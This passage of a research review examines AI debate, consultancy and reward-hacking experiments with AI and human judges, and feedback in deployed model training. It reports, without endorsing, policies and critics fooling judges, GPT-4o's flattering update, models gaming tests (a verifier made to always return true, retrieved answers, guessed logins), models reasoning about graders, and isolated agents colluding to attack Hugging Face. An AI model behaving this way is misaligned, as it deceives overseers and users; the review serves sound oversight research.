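(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between them. The stability may matter more than the extra two points. On tasks with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

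To track the judge's quality, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and FP is the number it accepts.

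Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the judge's performance. In a hypothetical example, 750 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 675 of those and 50 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 87.5% and its MCC is 0.68. If the policy then learns to fool the judge into accepting 225 wrong answers, along with 735 right ones, the judge's accuracy is still 76%, but its MCC drops to 0.18. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline and held up much longer with debate.

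The results come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and spent about half of each batch training Bob, so slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking.

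### Critics who hack the judge

Debate didn't remove the incentive to fool the judge, and it gave Bob that incentive too. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which kept the game balanced. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also have kept some good objections from the judge.

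Even with the limit, Bob wrote in bold and capitals and complained about trivial ambiguities. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did, and he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. The reward also overrode Alice's instructions when the experimenters told her to give wrong answers, and training brought her back to about the usual peak accuracy. That is encouraging, but a model can unlearn an instruction in a prompt more easily than a goal it has acquired in training.

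Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case whatever the truth. They don't mind if he lies, as long as Alice's solutions improve. But a judge who falls for Bob's tricks may also miss his valid points. In a separate test, the experimenters rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, based on known answers. He improved slowly, although another version of the test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from them.

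An even weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words, held up worst with Alice alone, better with a critique, and best when Alice could also reply. The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations, and Alice answered with accusations in capital letters. Two other remedies made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, as human raters often do, the policy hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

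Kenton and colleagues also report that early runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an untrained critic is enough. A likely reason for the difference is that choosing among 50 solutions can't introduce a trick that none of them contains, whereas long training can find one that works on a frozen critic.

With the verifiable reward, the policy earned much more on its training problems than on new ones, and with the AI judge this difference was smaller. Kenton and colleagues say they don't understand why, but in an appendix they conjecture that mathematical skill is specific to a question, while a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question. The smaller difference may therefore come from hacking that carried over to new problems, rather than from an advantage of AI judges.

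Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and its critics gained the advantage. They learned to condemn solutions harshly, whether or not the solutions were correct. In a longer version of the game, they first agreed with Alice's counterpart and then attacked in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept getting more accurate. This is possible because a policy learns from differences in reward. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average.

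Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's policy had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began. They think this led the team to weaken the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems. The other team's critics could also write several times as much as Bob. The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest, because Bob also hacked the judge until the word limit curbed this behavior.

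The details are a poor guide to how people would judge, since few would believe a solution because it contains a note saying that the judge is convinced. The general danger may still apply to human judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents this. Testing the hypothesis on people would take an enormous number of human verdicts, so the evidence comes from AI judges.

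### The gap in ability and the quality of the judge

Developers who have to rely on a weaker judge need to know how much weaker it can be. Engels and colleagues estimated this by giving each model two ratings in every game they studied, one as the overseer and one as the opponent. As in chess, the difference between the ratings predicts who wins, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time. They then measured how these ratings change with a model's general ability. In their main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more persuasive. When one model hid a flaw in a program and another had to find it, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. The better attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they weren't more deceptive.

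By these estimates, oversight generally becomes less reliable as the gap widens. The curves come from models instructed to misbehave, which may differ from models that have learned to misbehave. The measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, so it also partly measures human approval.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) questions whether the gap is what matters. Wang trained two very small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from frozen judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. In one solution that a judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

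The table shows what happened to the smaller policy under three judges from the same family. Accuracy started at 33% in each case.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9% | 68%, then 100% |
| 3 billion | 25% | 57%, then 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% | 47%, then 58% |

Larger judges were more resistant, but Wang detected no improvement in the policy's mathematics even with the best of them. With correct answers as the reward, the larger policy improved by about 5 percentage points, while the smaller one again made no clear progress. The judge therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller policy's weak results.

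To measure how deeply a policy fools its judge, Wang uses

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts later. The 3-billion judge went from about 27% to 86% with the smaller policy, so h was about 0.8. Across twelve combinations of policy and judge, h was lower when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start.

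The speed of hacking is harder to explain. The smaller policy fooled the 3-billion judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion judge, even though the 3-billion judge had a greater lead over its policy. This counts against the idea that a judge's lead protects it, but Wang says that twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge's own skill.

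If a judge's vulnerability depends on the capability gap between judge and policy, human verdicts will become easier to exploit with each new generation of AI, because human abilities stay roughly fixed. Better training and tools for human judges would help more if vulnerability depends on the judge's own skill. Wang's study has only one case in which the judge is smaller than the policy, which is the closest to a person supervising a more capable AI. The policy fooled that judge almost completely, but it did the same to a judge of its own size, so a wider gap could hardly have made the result worse.

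## Experiments with people as judges and evaluators

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so experiments have mostly tested how well people judge a modest number of finished debates. These experiments can show whether people decide better after hearing both sides, but not how a model would learn to influence its judges over a long training run.

### Debates about short stories

The earliest results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with up to three short excerpts. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with the story. The excerpts made them more accurate, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. Each writer had worked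 without seeing the other side's case, so neither could reply to the other.

The group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), kept only the better half of their judges, and allowed five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

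In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story at all. The 19 participants, mostly competitive debaters, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. The baseline was again consultancy, with a single adviser.

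In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges chose the correct one of two answers.

| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
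| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people with no help at all were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%.

The second row differs from the others, probably because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who lied fooled the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy therefore worked less well as consultants became more skilled, while debate worked better with more skilled debaters. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges, whose accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did. This is some of the best evidence for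 debate, since an oversight method needs to keep working as AI improves.

Accuracy makes the judges look better than they were, because it ignores confidence. Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Being sure and wrong is very costly. Someone who is right 80% of the time averages −0.72 before the penalty if they always say 80%, but −1.34 if they always say 99%. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions the averages ran from −1.16 to −1.24, so those judges would have scored better by declaring a coin toss at the start.

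Hiding the story matters because it creates a gap that debate can easily fill. The judge starts with almost no idea which answer is right, and each certified quotation supplies some of the missing evidence. Judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so they weren't just reading it in pieces. Still, they lacked only access to the text, which they could have understood. Without such a gap, debate gave Kenton and colleagues' AI judges little or no advantage. The judges in the two negative studies could also look at the story, but they had fewer rounds and couldn't ask questions, so the hidden text may not explain the whole difference.

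### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

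Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56.0%, but raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. When a consultant argued against a participant's correct answer, mainstream participants kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Broadly trusting the scientific consensus evidently doesn't help people much against a fluent argument about a particular claim.

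These debaters had reference sources that the judges lacked. Carro and colleagues' debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no private documents, so their only advantage was what the model knew and how well it argued. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people in total, along with more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, mirror life and quantum computers. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them and gave up. After reading three rounds of debate on the specific question, they answered it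 again. About half the participants in the debate experiment began with the wrong general belief.

Ninety-two people judged these debates, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If debate didn't favour the truth, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The result remained significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

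These results are encouraging, but 57.6% is not a high score when there are two options. If 92 people each tossed a coin to choose, they would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong at the end.

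In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had just read about. This wasn't significantly better than guessing, so the result doesn't show that the debate had corrected their underlying beliefs.

The choice of topics also limits the findings. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. Many of the false statements depend on one general misconception, so anyone who remembers Concorde can reject the false account of American policy without following the argument. Nothing in the set requires a long chain of reasoning. The participants were English speakers recruited online, and they read each debate once.

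### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted existing answers into 72 groups, each with the answers of three people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 could outvote two at 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Under both methods, 14 more groups were right after the debate than before it. After the debate, weighting made only two more groups right than a simple majority did.

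Actual discussion was less useful. In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

AI judges gave much less consistent results. The table compares accuracy before and after each procedure. Its individual AI judges answered without instructions about what to believe.

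| Judge | Procedure | Before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Three people | Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
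| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with assigned beliefs | Debate, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | No |

The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. To create AI judges who were wrong as often as people, the experimenters instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the experimenters told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first of these instructions.

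Discussion sometimes led AI judges to abandon correct answers. In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. This fits what jury theory implies about shared mistakes, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

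### Helping people evaluate

In recursive reward modelling and amplification, the person gets help with a task instead of hearing two sides argue about it. In 2021, Jeff Wu and others at OpenAI combined the two ideas in an early experiment on summarising books. They trained a model to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could give feedback without reading the book, because they could judge each summary against the shorter text it summarised. The finished summaries were sensible, and a few matched human-written ones. However, the experimenters had fixed the way of splitting the task, whereas H in amplification chooses each subquestion based on earlier answers. A fixed split can also lose information. If a clue in chapter two looks trivial at the time, the first summary may leave it out, and nobody working on later summaries will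 know that it's missing.

Arguments can be harder than stories to split into parts that people can judge separately. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for amplification, which needs the parts to be easier to judge than the whole.

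Critiques point out possible flaws in a piece of work without breaking it into parts. In 2022, another group led by Saunders found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI followed this in 2024 with a model trained to find bugs in code. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which is a serious drawback if the person can't tell real bugs from invented ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar problem in fact-checking, where AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing errors.

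Evaluators have to decide whether to trust an answer as well as find its flaws. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that decision under realistic conditions. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and they saw the answer it actually favoured. A participant who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to an AI model, which is significantly worse than if they had always agreed with it. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy but helped on the questions the AI got wrong, which are the cases oversight is meant for. However, the researchers hadn't planned to test this.

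The second study gave people far more time. Each of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched the questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, so a better assistant might have made a difference.

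More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims, whether or not the conclusion followed. Ten other people, who used web searches but never saw an AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that AI answers make people do worse, but seeing them didn't obviously help.

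Bowman and others had been more optimistic in 2022, when they found that people working with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who talked to the model for more than one turn did worse. The simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise copying the model might explain much of the original success. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 75% of the others right. Together they score 80% without the person evaluating any of the model's answers. If a better model also knows everything the person knows, this strategy gives the pair no advantage over the model alone.

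This makes agreement with the AI a hard baseline to beat. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed human judges who only read a frontier model's argument for its preferred answer. The consultancy experiments don't provide this comparison, because their consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

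### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The evaluator's job may also become harder as training proceeds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), giving people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. They report that the models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming problems.

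In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the story. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to give convincing answers without learning to give correct ones. The original team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, although they didn't mention these restrictions in their paper.

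When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the stories cut, so the missing text can't be the only cause. They reran only one of the settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and object only to treating these figures as a measure of what ordinary training does.

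That objection seems right, and it greatly weakens the 24.1% figure as evidence about deployed systems. Despite its faulty set-up, the experiment still gives some idea of what training might reward on the hardest tasks, where a model may be unable to find the truth, its evaluator may be unable to check the answer, and a longer context window will not help.

The programming result is more relevant to replacing human judges, because the reward came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem. If the result holds, a model can become better at misleading people without being rewarded for it, by learning to write code that passes weak tests and looks plausible. A more mundane explanation is also possible. Chandna and colleagues point out that the experiment's code limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that were hard for anyone to read.

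### AI judges as substitutes for people

Results from AI judges sometimes carry over to people. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kirchner and others in which training a model to write solutions that a weaker AI could check also made them easier for hurried people to check. But in Khan and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy by 22 percentage points with AI judges and by only 10 with people, because people were much better at detecting when a lone consultant was misleading them. Testing only AI judges would have overstated debate's advantage. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4, so testing only that model would have missed the benefit. Because the errors run in both directions, no simple correction can convert results from AI judges into results for people, or the reverse.

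Giving an AI judge a human profile doesn't necessarily make it a better imitation of a person. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of people like their participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for AI judges without profiles. The profiles therefore made the AI judges more accurate but less like the people. The close match without profiles shows only that the averages agree. Two judges can each be right 70% of the time but make different mistakes, and a debater in training would look for the mistakes of the judge it faced.

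In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people became more confident after both debate and consultancy, whether or not they had become more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident after both. A rule that weights votes by confidence, or sends cases the judge is unsure about to an expert, could therefore work well with one kind of judge and badly with the other.

An AI judge is still a cheap way to find obvious weaknesses in a debate format, such as rewarding long-windedness. But developers need to test the format on people before they rely on people to judge real debates. Conversely, the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues' human judges achieved is no reason to trust a training run in which a small language model judges the debates.

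## The feedback that deployed AI systems are trained on

Experimenters usually study one source of feedback at a time to measure its effects. Companies that sell AI models combine several, and the mix has become more complicated since 2022. That year, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions almost entirely from human feedback. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model.

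OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broader recipe for training the models in ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't say how it weights them.

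Companies also publish system cards, which report how they trained and tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) shows all three kinds of feedback in use. Paid workers choose between answers. Reinforcement learning covers mathematics, programming and using a computer's graphical interface, with either a language model or a fixed program as the grader. The overall aim is a model whose behaviour fits the values in Anthropic's constitution, which people wrote.

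The card doesn't say how much of the training uses each kind. The training summary in Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview is almost word for word the same. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful change in November's version either.

### Which parts of the four schemes are in use

Reward modelling has become standard practice. Recursive reward modelling adds the idea that an earlier model should help people evaluate a later one, and this idea is now used in a looser form. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to search Mythos 5.1's training episodes for cheating, and asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of its alignment assessment. Anthropic describes using what the searches found to repair or remove training tasks, whereas recursive reward modelling would feed an assistant's advice into each reward.

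Training on answers from other models resembles the last step of amplification, in which X learns to imitate the combined answers. But neither company describes having a person split questions among copies of the model, or training a human predictor to imitate that person. Neither mentions debate in its summary of training, although Google DeepMind has tested it on a Gemini model. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning seems furthest from practice, because in these training methods graders score the model's work and the model doesn't have to infer a hidden reward by working beside a person. The summaries are so short that a company could be using any of these methods without saying so.

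### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

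The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more when

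0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true when w is more than one third. Starting from zero, a change that raises w by 0.2 does no harm. Two such changes bring it to 0.4, and the policy now earns more by flattering.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so it was not an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

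This is good evidence that human approval can reward flattery in a real product, but weaker evidence against human feedback in general. Quick ratings from users probably made the model worse, but experts who had spent a long time talking to it came closest to catching the problem. The primary signal that had limited flattery may also have come partly from human judgments, though OpenAI doesn't say.

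A learned reward can also encourage unwanted behaviour that no user asked for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which did the same. A subtler quirk could pass from one model to the next in the same way and be harder to spot.

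### Code that passes the tests

Flattery doesn't work on a test suite, but a program can pass the tests without doing its job. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote to themselves during training. In one, a model considers leaving the required analysis worthless and making the function that verifies it always return "true".

More recent models have also looked up answers to the problems they were given. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes programming tools, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its agents could use to reach GitHub, a site that hosts code, the agents tried other commands.

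Asking a model not to cheat doesn't reliably reduce reward hacking. In a 2025 test by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an added request not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Hacking can be measured more cleanly on problems with no legitimate solution, because any pass must be a hack. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model's hack rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. The older Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% without the prompt and 37.5% with it. The table compares these results with measurements from training and ordinary use.

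| Setting | What the evaluators counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test, 2025 | Attempts with reward hacking | 70–95%, depending on the prompt |
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | Successes that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems | Attempts with reward hacking | 20.0–37.5%, depending on the prompt |
| Mythos 5.1 on unfamiliar computer-use tasks | Attempts with reward hacking | About 15% |
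| Users' coding sessions, studied by Transluce | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight | Nearly 2% |
| Mythos 5.1 in training, coding tasks | Episodes in which cheating earned a reward | About 0.06% |

The rates differ largely because they measure different things. The first four come from tests, some of which evaluators designed to tempt the model. The last rate, 0.06%, includes only cheating that worked and that Anthropic's classifier, itself an AI model, recognised. On a comparable set of tasks, the classifier flagged attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests in roughly 20% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, although it isn't always clear whether such an attempt is wrong.

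Even so, the low figure suggests that a company that looks for cheating in its training can keep most of it from being rewarded. Earlier Claude models had rates between 0.12% and 0.44% on the same family of coding tasks. A repair to a faulty checking program also holds in every later run, whereas thousands of human raters are harder to correct.

Faults in training tasks can be hard to find. Some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and models that guessed their way in received more reward. When Anthropic later tested Claude models on tasks without this fault, every model still looked for a way past the login screen every time. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks and found that about half either encouraged hacking or made it possible. It had checked new tasks before using them, but the older models it used for these checks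 weren't capable enough to find the ways to hack them. It also hadn't rechecked older tasks after improving its methods.

A newer model may therefore be able to exploit a task that was safe for the previous one. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It has also found that weaker models can spot more of the ways to exploit a task if they get much more computing time and better instructions. This somewhat supports the hope behind recursive reward modelling, that a weaker system with enough help can check a stronger one.

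The damage may also spread beyond the tests. Rogero describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

### Models that reason about their graders

Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that a policy can gain by predicting the verdicts of any grader, human or not, that makes learnable mistakes. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5.1 was reasoning about its graders during training. A rater model flagged episodes in which Mythos 5.1 wrote about being graded although its instructions hadn't mentioned a grader. This happened in most of the longer programming episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little afterwards, so the behavior had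 probably developed before then. In tasks meant to teach good values, the rate was around 5% by the end. Anthropic thinks that most of the flagged episodes involved no gaming, and the rater could detect only reasoning that the model wrote out.

These thoughts can be specific. In an example that OpenAI published, a model doesn't know whether its grader is an AI or a simple program. It guesses that a language model may be judging how believable its answer is, then considers that the scoring may depend on certain keywords.

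According to Rogero, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whose preferences OpenAI's o3 model would follow when the grader's differed from the person's. They trained o3 on statements about the preferences of users, developers and the grading algorithm. The model strongly favoured the grading algorithm's preferences, and more so as training went on.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They seemed to be trying mainly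 to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they wanted to deceive the scorer, not a person. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning. But they read the reasoning of many agents, and it is hard to explain in any other way why the agents put so much effort into understanding the scorer.

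Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion to remove people from the feedback would still change what a policy is rewarded for learning. Knowing exactly which inputs a test suite uses doesn't make someone better at flattering a customer. But if an algorithmic grader has an exploitable fault, the policy has an incentive to model the grader instead of human approval.

### Deployed systems as evidence

Deployed systems can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, and an experimenter would have had little reason to count mentions of goblins. These cases also involve the most capable models, long training and, for ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of users. Few experiments on debate or amplification come close to that scale.

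Identifying what caused a problem is much harder. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked the thumbs-up signal. Anthropic warns that it trained each of its models on a different mix of tasks, so a difference in cheating between models may come from the tasks. Removing half the exploitable tasks, for example, could halve rewarded cheating even if the model were just as likely to cheat on the tasks that remained.

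Companies also choose what to publish. Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's draft assessment and judged it accurate, but objected to some omissions, including separate accounts of two other incidents. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe these incidents, and that it considered them less worrying than the one it did report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for Mythos 5.2 on similar grounds. The card reports that awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little indication of how the model would otherwise have behaved.

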